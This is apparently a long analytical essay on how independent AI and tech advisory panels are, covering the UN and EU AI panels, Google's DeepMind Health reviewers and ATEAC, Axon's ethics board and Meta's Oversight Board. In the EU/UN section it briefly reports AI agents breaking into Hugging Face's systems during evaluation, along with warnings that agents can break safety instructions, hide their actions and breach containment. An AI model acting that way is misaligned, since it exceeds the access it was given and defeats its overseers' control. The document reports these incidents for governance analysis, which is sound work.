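The constitutional rules on appointment and removal bind the federal government, not private companies, and a company can promise by contract to dismiss an advisor only for cause. Corporate law limits how far directors can sign away their authority, but this promise would leave them free to reject the advice, so a company that keeps at-will removal does so by choice. The promise is safest in a contract that the advisor can enforce, because management can often amend a charter on its own.

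### Two AI panels on the scientific model

The United Nations and the European Union have each set up a panel of scientists to advise on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets detailed rules for the EU panel. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models.

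| | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | EU AI Act scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 members | 60 members, the legal maximum |
| Appointment | General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call | Commission, after an open call |
| Term | Three years, from February 2026 | Two years, from June 2026, renewable |
| Removal | The founding resolution has no procedure | Commission may dismiss members who no longer meet the independence or confidentiality rules |
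| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose them before and after appointment | Members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and their declarations are public |
| Funding | Existing UN resources and published donations | Commission pays fees for tasks its AI Office requests |
| Powers | Annual reports and shorter briefs; no power to demand information | Formal alerts about risks; requests for company documents, which need the AI Office's approval |

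Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be from them. Developing countries wanted governments to guide its administration and have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel ended up with more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers need government approval. The AI panel's findings do not need UN approval, and the UN staff who support it do not direct its scientific work.

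There was wider agreement that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. The resolution allows such members if they disclose these jobs, and it allows up to two members from any one employer. The National Academies' policy would normally bar those four from working on a report that might affect their employers' finances.

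The United States objected to the panel, partly because of what it called the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, Inquirer Plus reported. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The American delegate also refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies. The panel has no such authority, and its role is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy.

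Those instructions may have made the panel cautious. After it published its preliminary report in July 2026, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argued that an apparent attempt at neutrality had produced a definition of AI that left out the people who build it.

The panel was blunter in September, when it published a brief on an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity practices and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Including industry employees evidently did not stop the panel from criticising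 a leading company's practices. However, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the founding resolution does not require anything like the Academies' anonymous review.

The members' three-year terms may give them less security than they appear to. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Governments that disliked the panel's work could then change its mandate or let it lapse without dismissing any members.

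The EU panel has stronger powers, and the companies whose models it examines have no say over its members. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This takes a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it and decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures. It can also close the alert, and the regulation does not require it to publish its reasons, so its duty to respond is only partial.

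The member leading a task can also request a company's confidential documents if a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give the panel its reasons if it refuses. If it approves the request, the Commission can demand the documents from the company, but only the panel members working on that task may see them.

The panel is less independent of the Commission, which it advises. The Commission appoints its members, decides whether to renew them after two years and judges whether they still meet the conditions for staying. It also pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. The panel's opinions are normally public, but the Commission can withhold them to protect trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic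 interests of the Union", a phrase the regulation does not define.

These weaknesses have had little time to affect the panel's work. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. When members first met in person on 23 November, they were still deciding the scope of their initial work, and the Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert.

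### Protecting the report and protecting the person

Private deliberation, outside review and publication without the sponsor's approval protect a report's independence. These safeguards work well at the National Academies because the sponsor does not choose the authors and cannot reappoint or dismiss them.

ACIP also had such procedures, including open meetings and public votes. They did not stop Kennedy from replacing the members, and the new committee could use the same procedures to reach different conclusions. A standing committee therefore needs protection for its members as well as its reports.

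An advisory committee's opinions need protection as well as its members. An EU panel member may be hard to dismiss mid-term, but the Commission could still withhold an opinion. If the members could publish a version without the confidential details, the Commission would have less power to suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

Conflict-of-interest rules protect a report from its authors' financial interests, but they can also give officials a pretext for dismissing an expert whose advice they dislike. Kennedy cited conflicts of interest as his reason for clearing out ACIP, and the EU Commission can dismiss an advisor it judges no longer independent. The Academies' definition leaves less room for pretext because it lists the relevant relationships and sets a $15,000 threshold. It would be safer still if someone other than the recipient of the advice decided whether an advisor had broken the rules.

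Most AI company panels resemble the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) more than a National Academies committee, because they advise the same managers repeatedly. A company could instead pay an outside institution for each study, let the institution choose the authors, and agree in advance that the report will be published. The reports would be more credible, but their authors would know less about the company, and no outside advisors would be there to object to decisions made between studies.

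## Google's two outside panels: the DeepMind Health reviewers and ATEAC

Between 2016 and 2019, Google's corporate group created two panels of outsiders to examine its work. The first had unusual freedom to investigate the health division of DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google had bought in 2014, and it lasted almost three years. The second, ATEAC, lasted nine days and never met. Most mechanisms for insulating advisors are meant to stop a company from dismissing them for unwelcome advice, but neither panel ended for that reason.

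### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind announced its health division and a panel of nine Independent Reviewers together in February 2016. The division's main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerts doctors and nurses when test results suggest kidney damage. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. People who trusted hospitals with their records might still not want a company so close to Google to hold them.

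Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, appointed the reviewers personally. He decided which fields the panel should cover, then looked for people with a reputation for integrity who would be willing "to yell at us". The reviewers elected their own chair, the former MP Julian Huppert. They took no pay, as a mark of independence, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference.

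In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said that its members had signed no confidentiality agreement, could speak to the press whenever they wished and set their own agenda. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had taken "a little more convincing" to accept the lack of a confidentiality agreement. The panel's one obligation was to publish a report each year.

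The reviewers could also hire investigators without DeepMind's approval, which was probably their most useful power. A security firm they hired spent two weeks examining the app and the data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. A law firm read DeepMind's unredacted contracts. Specialists recommended by medical royal colleges assessed whether the products would help patients, and an ergonomics consultancy found that clinicians could not use the app while wearing surgical gloves.

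The reviewers had access and money, but that did not make them experts. After a press briefing in 2017, Quartz reported that they did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

### What the reviewers criticised

In 2017 the panel criticised DeepMind's original data agreement with the Royal Free as unclear. It also thought DeepMind had underestimated how hard it would be to introduce its products across the health service, and had done too little to explain to the public its relationship with Google.

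The most contentious question was whether DeepMind had broken the law by using the patient records. The panel's lawyers found no evidence that it had breached its contracts or patient confidentiality. They concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on behalf of the hospital, the Royal Free, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. That same week, the UK's privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law.

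medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, accused DeepMind of using the panel's report as an alibi. It argued that companies could already test such products without confidential records and that DeepMind had chosen not to. The lawyers' opinion doesn't answer this complaint, because a company can keep to its contract and still take more data than it needs.

In its second report, published in June 2018, the panel pressed DeepMind to explain how it intended to make money and warned it against locking hospitals into its systems (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel did not object to the cloud service but wanted DeepMind to say exactly what the promise meant.

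The panel also asked whether DeepMind's promises would survive a new chief executive or an order from Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind. Many of those promises went beyond what the law required, so no regulator would enforce them. It recommended that DeepMind find a way to make them last.

DeepMind replied publicly to both reports, although the panel's published terms did not require it to. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) conceded that the first year had "not been an easy ride". King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's challenges "make us better". The replies had some substance, because DeepMind continued to publish its hospital contracts, as the panel had recommended, and reported what it was doing about each group of security weaknesses.

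### How the health panel ended

By 2017 the reviewers had decided that they could not keep working unpaid, since some were losing money by serving. They considered asking a foundation to pay them, which they thought would make them more independent, but preferred a fee from DeepMind. They and DeepMind agreed on £6,157 a year.

The new terms also gave DeepMind's Head of Applied AI the final decision on new reviewers. Members agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing findings outside the annual report. DeepMind still could not veto criticism, but the panel was now formally less independent than when it started. There is no sign that this softened its second report, which was tougher than the first.

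On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced that the Streams team would join Google (*Scaling Streams with Google*). The panel closed as a result. DeepMind explained that a UK-focused body was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

That explanation is plausible, and nothing suggests that DeepMind moved the team to escape its critics. But Google could have added foreign members to the panel or kept it for the British hospitals. It had no obligation to do either, because the reviewers' agreement was with DeepMind. Five months earlier, the reviewers had asked whether DeepMind's commitments could outlast a decision by its owners. Such a decision then ended their own panel, and longer terms for individual reviewers would not have prevented that.

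### ATEAC, day by day

Google adopted AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Air Force analyse drone footage. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was supposed to help the company apply those principles.

On 26 March 2019, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced ATEAC's eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). They were the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientist De Kai, the drone executive Dyan Gibbens, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary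 of their discussions. The council could not veto projects, but Walker said its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

Some AI experts objected to Gibbens and James immediately. Gibbens ran a company that worked in energy and defence, and appointing her so soon after Maven seemed tactless. But she was the only member whose main expertise was in drones, and without someone from that industry, the council would have known less about one of Google's most disputed lines of work.

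Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying that the council was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work" (Android Authority, *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess*).

**1 April.** Google employees published a petition for James's removal. More than 1,600 had signed by the end of the next day.

On 3 April, Vox reported that Gibbens was also the subject of a petition. Vox doubted that Google would use the council to guide internal decisions at all, and expected it to serve as public relations (extract reproduced in pbokelly, 2019, *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*).

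On 4 April, when nearly 2,500 employees had signed the petition against James, Google closed the council. It said that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

### The argument over Kay Coles James

The petitioners described James as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They based this on her public statements and on the work of the Heritage Foundation, which had lobbied against legal protections for LGBTQ people. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, 2019), they argued that the harms of AI tend to follow existing patterns of discrimination, and that Google should therefore have given a central role to people from vulnerable communities. They thought appointing James endorsed her views and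 lent them Google's authority. Other critics complained that Google had chosen her to please conservatives rather than for expertise in AI.

James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, replied that a company with so much control over what Americans read should listen to a wide range of people, including conservatives who suspected it of suppressing their views. She rejected being called a bigot. At 12, she recalled, she was one of the black children who integrated a white school in Virginia, where other pupils stuck pins in her and pushed her down the stairs. She had expected to disagree with other members and to have her thinking tested. James also had long experience in local, state and federal government, which could be useful to a company facing new regulation.

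James's argument is a good reason to include a conservative, but not a reason to choose her in particular. The petitioners gave a good reason to include people whom AI might harm, but Google could have included them without excluding James. The underlying disagreement was about whether her views on transgender people were a legitimate political position or disqualified her from advising on products that transgender people use, and more information about her would not have settled it.

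Neither side disputed that James was independent of Google. She led her own organisation, had criticised the company and, according to Futurism, would not have been paid. Her opponents questioned the legitimacy of her selection, which can be in doubt even when an advisor is hard for a company to influence. Legitimacy here means that people affected by the council's work have good reason to accept how Google chose its members.

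### What the council might have done

In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) wrote that the council's members would have spent a whole day of their first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying or analysing people, such as by their posture or the sound of their speech. She stressed that the council was meant to advise Google, not control it, and that Google had wanted members it would never employ.

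She believed that everyone would be less safe without the council, including the disadvantaged communities on whose behalf people had attacked it. Her claim is hard to assess because Google could have ignored the members' advice on the policy. But when the council closed, Google lost an already scheduled outside review of a technology that worried its own staff.

In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that James had since lost her position at Heritage after criticism from conservatives and Trump allies. This suggests that James was less extreme than some people who might have replaced her, though it does not answer the petitioners' objection to her views.

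### The six questions

| | DeepMind Health reviewers | ATEAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks? | A DeepMind founder; from 2018, a DeepMind executive had the final say | Google, without published criteria |
| Who pays? | DeepMind funded the panel's work; members were unpaid until the 2018 fee | Unpaid |
| Who can remove? | One-year initial terms; no published protection against closure | Appointed for 2019; no published protection against removal or closure |
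| What can they see? | Broad access, including unredacted contracts and the data centre | Google's projects and plans, with no published right to demand information |
| Who may speak publicly? | All members; from 2018, with notice for separate publications | Members could share general lessons; Google would publish the summary |
| Must the company answer? | No published duty, but DeepMind replied to both reports | No published duty |

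The health panel had stronger arrangements than ATEAC for getting information and publishing. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes Vox, which suggested after ATEAC closed that a better board would publish specific recommendations and that Google should say whether it had followed them and why. DeepMind's reviewers, within the same corporate group, had already worked much like this.

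### Bad choices or a bad process?

One explanation for ATEAC's failure is that Google picked the wrong people. Staff petitioned Google to remove James, not to close the council, so a different choice of members might have avoided the crisis. The health panel lends this explanation some support. Suleyman had picked its members without an open call, a method they themselves called "ad hoc", yet no staff revolt drove any of them out. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a panel on hospital software was less likely to divide people politically than a council on the ethics of AI.

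Better choices would also have been hard to agree on. Google was facing accusations of bias against conservatives, and appointing almost any prominent conservative might have angered some of its staff. Removing James after naming her was risky too. The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* pointed out during the dispute that backing down could anger conservatives who already distrusted the company.

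The other explanation is that Google had no selection process it could defend. The announcement listed the members' achievements but did not explain why Google wanted this particular group. According to Bryson, Google wanted people who knew things it didn't, came from varied backgrounds, would criticise it bluntly, and could listen and change their minds. These criteria are sensible, but Google explained them to the members and left them out of the announcement.

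The public therefore had to guess at Google's reasons. Critics concluded that Google was appeasing the right, and even some employees who defended James's appointment called the council "a political creation". According to the petitioners, the person who took credit for appointing her had justified it as "diversity of thought" (Common Dreams, 2019), but that phrase could justify appointing almost anyone.

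Nobody outside Google had helped choose the members, so nobody else had a reason to defend the choice. The members could not defend it either, because they had never met as a council, and Bryson had not yet looked closely at who the others were when the controversy began. Bryson's list of press coverage includes a headline in which a panel member complains that Google "Pulled The Plug Rather Than Defend Themselves".

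The choice of James started the dispute, but the selection process better explains why Google dissolved the whole council instead of only removing her. Published selection criteria would not have persuaded people who thought her views disqualified her, but they would have let people argue about whether she met the criteria, and might have led Google to choose a conservative who knew more about AI. A requirement to balance viewpoints, like the one for US federal advisory committees, would have helped less, because the two sides disagreed about which views the council should include.

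An outside institution could have invited nominations, chosen the members and published its reasons. Google could then have answered the charge that it was buying political favour, and the institution would have had reason to defend its choices to protect its own reputation.

### Pressure from staff and the public

Protecting members from dismissal would not have saved ATEAC. If Google had promised to remove members only for misconduct, James could have kept her seat, but Acquisti could still have left and Google could still have closed the council. A binding promise to keep the council open for a year would have been harder for Google to get out of, but members would still have needed information and cooperation from Google's employees, thousands of whom had just opposed one member's appointment.

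Advisors should also be less insulated from staff and the public than from management, because employees who protest against an appointment are scrutinising the company, not escaping scrutiny as a manager does by removing a critic. Staff pressure can give a board's advice more weight, but at Google it ended ATEAC before the council had given any advice.

The employees who applied that pressure had little security themselves. Less than three weeks after ATEAC closed, two staff organisers accused Google of retaliating against them for their activism (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Google denied the accusation.

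## Axon's AI Ethics Board and the 2022 resignations

Unlike ATEAC, which Google closed before it could meet, Axon's AI Ethics Board met for four years and changed several of the company's decisions before most of its members resigned over a plan for armed drones. Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police, so the board's advice mattered most to the people police use these products on, who would never buy them.

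### How the board worked

Axon founded the board in April 2018 to advise on AI-powered policing products, but not to approve them. The company invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice community, most of whom declined. More than 40 groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, sent the new board an open letter asking it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras and to give a central role to people from heavily policed communities.

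*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board was appointed, paid and staffed. Axon chose the first members, and sitting members suggested and ratified later ones. A member could earn $15,000 in a year with two full meetings, though some refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board. The centre drafted agendas and helped write reports, and its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. The board therefore had staff who did not work for Axon, although Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended its meetings.

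Members signed limited confidentiality agreements, which had put off some of the campaigners. Members could discuss a technology once it was public, but not while Axon was developing it. If Axon dropped a product, they could never talk about it publicly, even if they had persuaded the company to drop it.

When Axon founded the board, it promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work. Reports came out in June 2019, October 2019 and February 2021.

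At their first meeting, the members also drew up operating principles, worded as promises from Axon. The company would explain its algorithms and describe the data behind them. It would let the board discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks, and would consult members "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns". Employees with concerns could go to a designated colleague outside the AI team or to a board member who served as ombudsperson. The principles did not specify what would happen if the chief executive broke them.

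### Face recognition and other early successes

In its first report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It wanted the technology to be far more accurate and to work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders before any deployment. It asked Axon to reply publicly and to commit not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019).

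This was the board's best-known success, but Axon gave up little at the time. The company had already told the board that none of its employees were working on putting face matching into a product. Smith's promise was also narrower than the board's request. He wrote that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software*. The board had left the question open too, because its objection depended on how well the technology currently performed. The civil rights groups had wanted a ban that would remain even if the software improved.

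The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other successes. Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation on licence-plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. It had also rejected some of the board's advice. This is the members' own account of their influence, but they wrote it while resigning in protest, so they had little reason to flatter the company.

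### The Taser drone

Smith had described Taser drones in schools in a 2019 book. In 2021, Axon brought the board a more modest proposal, called Project ION, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board considered it for about a year, and in May 2022 voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot.

The former members later explained their reasons in a report, which the Policing Project (2023) summarised. They accepted that the drone might save lives, but feared that it would lead police to use force more often and that Black and other marginalised communities would bear most of the harm. They also doubted that police agencies would enforce their own rules, or that Axon could vet the people flying the drones. In case Axon went ahead anyway, they proposed safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police get legislative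 approval first.

On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone system as part of a plan to stop mass shootings. The drones would be stationed in the ceilings of schools and other public places, with live surveillance cameras to guide their operators. The board had never reviewed a plan for schools or for a surveillance network.

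At least some members knew the announcement was coming. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that Friedman "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. Yet a Policing Project lawyer told Gizmodo the board had been "blindsided". Both accounts can be true if members heard about the plan too late to discuss it properly.

The board then publicly called the plan a dangerous idea that went far beyond the one it had reviewed, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith announced a pause later that day, according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their signed statement on Monday 6 June, and the Policing Project gave up its role as the board's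 staff.

The board had 12 members at that point, up from 11 in June 2019. The Policing Project's press release of 6 June gave the number as 13, but its 2023 release refers to nine of "twelve members", which matches the 12 votes cast in May. If all 12 members voted in May, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported the limited pilot. That person was willing to see Axon test an armed police drone, but not to accept the school plan or the way Axon announced it.

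### Smith's reasons

Smith told the Associated Press that he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He argued that a remotely operated, non-lethal weapon would be better than the only workable response to a mass shooter then available, another person with a gun. He compared the drones to sprinklers, which a building has before a fire starts. He also thought the public should debate the idea, and rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the shooting.

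Friedman replied that a real emergency does not justify skipping a consultation about a product that is years away. By Axon's own best estimate, it would have nothing to deploy for a couple of years, so a few weeks of consulting the board would have caused almost no delay. In his view, the public dialogue that Smith called necessary "was really just jumping over the head of the board".

Smith was right that twelve advisors should not decide what the public gets to debate, but he could have published the idea as a question. Instead, Axon announced that development had begun. After the backlash, he said in a statement quoted by Government Fleet that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product", and acknowledged that Axon's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it "to move quickly". He also complained that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.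 His complaint is weaker because Axon had not given them a chance to question the plan before announcing it.

### What the resignations won and cost

The resignations contributed to the pause, though no one can say how much. Smith knew members were leaving when he announced the pause, because he said in the announcement that he regretted that some had withdrawn. But he was also facing wide public criticism, and the board had condemned the plan before the resignations.

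The pause did not last. The Markup reported that by April 2023 Axon was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots that The Markup called a military drone maker in its headline. Sky-Hero already sold some machines with a distraction device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones and had none for sale. The lack of a product is little evidence of whether the resignations had an effect, since Axon had never expected to have one so soon.

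The resignations had a more lasting effect on what the public knew. The former members' 2023 report gave lawmakers a detailed account of the drone's risks. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares also cited the lack of consultation when it proposed that the company stop developing the drones. Axon opposed the proposal, estimating that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis behind that figure when The Markup asked for it.

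Resignation works only once because advisors who have left have nothing more to withhold. A company may make concessions to keep its advisors, but once they leave, it has already suffered the bad publicity and can appoint people who ask for less. The nine had the most leverage on 5 June, when Smith knew they were leaving but they had not yet published their statement. They could have offered to stay if Axon signed an enforceable promise to consult them. Axon might not have agreed, and after four years of promises the members no longer trusted it. If they had stayed without new terms, Axon could have kept using their names to reassure the public.

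The members who resigned also lost their access to Axon. In their statement, they said they had had an "unparalleled view" of the products police suppliers were considering, which had let them warn the public and legislators. In 2019 the board had reported that Axon never refused its requests for information. A former member has no standing to make such requests and must ask through the press. By contrast, an outvoted American judge can publish a dissent and still hear the next case.

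### The replacement council

In September 2022, Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to replace the board. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year". It has one group in the United States and another in the United Kingdom. Its members include people who have been in prison and a mother who lost her son to gun violence, so its membership is closer than the old board's to what the civil rights groups asked for in 2018.

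The council that replaced the board shows fewer signs of independence. When The Markup investigated in 2023, an Axon executive vice president led the council, and Axon would not make council members available for interviews. Axon's website had no reports from the council and did not include its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon later published a year-end report on the council for 2023. The next year's edition became the Axon *Responsible Innovation Report*, which also covers the work of Axon's own Community Impact Team.

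| | AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks? | Axon picked the first members; sitting members ratified later ones | No selection procedure on Axon's page about the council |
| Who pays? | Axon, which also helped fund the board's outside staff | Not stated on that page |
| Who can remove? | No protection in the operating principles | No protection stated on that page |
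| What can they see? | Products in development, with detailed answers to questions | A limited number of early-stage products a year |
| Who may speak publicly? | Members, about technology that was already public | Axon publishes the annual report; no stated right for members |
| Must the company answer? | No, though Axon replied to the first report | No stated duty |

Pay was probably the old board's smallest problem. At the 2019 rates, members gave up at most $15,000 a year by leaving, and most had other work.

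### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Sentinel Colorado reported that the software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or high-risk, and another of 724 people wanted on serious criminal warrants. The officers did not learn of matches on patrol, because colleagues were to analyse the results later at the station.

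In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the 2019 decision as a pause and the trial as "early-stage field research", not a launch. He wrote that the technology had become much more accurate and that testing it outside the United States would help Axon evaluate it at home. He promised that a person would check every match, and that Axon would set the system to miss some people on the list rather than identify the wrong person.

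Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and that he wanted more evidence of improvement since his board's 2019 findings. He supported pilots in principle but said this one lacked transparency and accountability. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said. He did not think police or their suppliers should make such a decision without elected legislators.

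Axon's reply did not resolve his main objection. The company acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. In 2019 the board had asked for equal performance across races before any deployment. Axon can fairly argue that a trial in which officers receive no alerts is a way to measure performance, not a deployment. But the software was scanning members of the public, and Axon had not published evidence that the software met the board's condition.

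The first details released in 2026 covered how the trial had run, not the software's accuracy. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week. Police asked for three more weeks, but it was unclear whether they got them. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection. It expected a report from the police before the project went any further. Alberta's privacy commissioner had criticised the police for starting before her office had assessed the project, and her review was still under way in April, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The police maintained that the law required them only to submit a privacy assessment, not to wait for a response.

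### A duty to consult before announcing

Axon had promised to consult its board, but nobody could enforce the promise. DeepMind's health reviewers had agreed to warn the company before publishing findings outside their annual report. Axon's advisors needed a similar promise from Axon to warn them before it acted, with a fixed notice period and a penalty for breaking the promise.

The wording of Axon's operating principles was also too loose. Friedman believed they required Axon to consult the board before announcing the drone, and the promise to let the board discuss any risky technology under consideration supports him. But the more specific promise applied to "launching a product", and Smith could argue that he had launched nothing. A better rule would cover public announcements and field trials as well as sales. It would also treat a major change of use as a new proposal, so that a company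 could not consult its advisors about a drone for police emergencies and then announce one for schools.

An enforceable version could be a contract with the institution that staffs the board. The company would have to submit a written proposal and wait, perhaps 30 days, before announcing anything. If it broke the rule, it would owe the institution a sum large enough to deter it. The contract would need a faster procedure for emergencies, since a chief executive in Smith's position would certainly have claimed there was an emergency. A meeting within three days would be reasonable, and Axon had time for one in the nine days between the Uvalde shooting and its announcement.

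Consultation would not have given the board a veto, so Smith could still have announced the drones over its objections. But he would have heard those objections before committing himself in public, when it was easier to change course. The rule should also require the company to publish the advice alongside its announcement. Smith wrote that the Edmonton trial was proceeding "with insights from" the new council but did not say what those insights were, so readers cannot tell whether the council supported the trial or objected to it.

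## Meta's Oversight Board and the trust that funds it

When Meta created the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, it put far more in writing than Axon did for its advisors. A trust holds the board's money, a company owned by the trust employs its staff, and legal agreements set out who may appoint, pay or remove almost everyone involved. Unlike Google's and Axon's advisors, the board can overrule the company about a particular post and has a right to a reply when it recommends a change of policy.

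### A trust, a company and a board

Meta's trust agreement, *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), made the company (then called Facebook) the settlor, which is the party that creates a trust and puts property into it. The trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, set up to fund and protect a board that makes independent decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Most private trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse the money, but this one has no such beneficiaries.

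A corporate trustee, part of the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, holds the trust's money and keeps its accounts. Between three and eleven individual trustees decide how to spend the money. The six named in the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. The 2019 agreement entitled each of them to $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, so Meta can't cut their pay on its own or let inflation erode it. The US Constitution protects federal judges' pay from cuts but not from inflation.

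The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which the individual trustees manage. The company employs the staff and signs contracts with the board members, who hear the cases. The board had 20 members in July 2026, according to its report on AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

Members serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Under the company's agreement, as amended in August 2023 (Oversight Board, 2023), the trustees may end a member's contract early only if they find that the member has failed to meet the requirements of the contract or the board's rules, including a code of conduct. The trustees may not interfere with the board's choice of cases or its decisions. These limits come close to the ban that Schuett and colleagues recommended on removing members over the substance of their decisions. Members are paid each quarter unless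 the trustees find bad faith or abuse. Those doing similar work should get similar terms, which makes it hard to reward a friendly member with a higher fee.

### Where Meta keeps a say

Meta correctly says in *Oversight Board Facts* that it "can't fire board members", but it appoints the trustees, who can fire them. The table shows who makes each important decision under the 2019 trust agreement and the 2023 company agreement.

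| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's say |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing individual trustees | Meta | Free choice, except that board members cannot be trustees |
| Keeping a trustee after a five-year term | Meta | Can require the trustee to resign without giving a reason |
| Removing a trustee at other times | Corporate trustee, if the other individual trustees agree | Can act alone after certain formal accusations |
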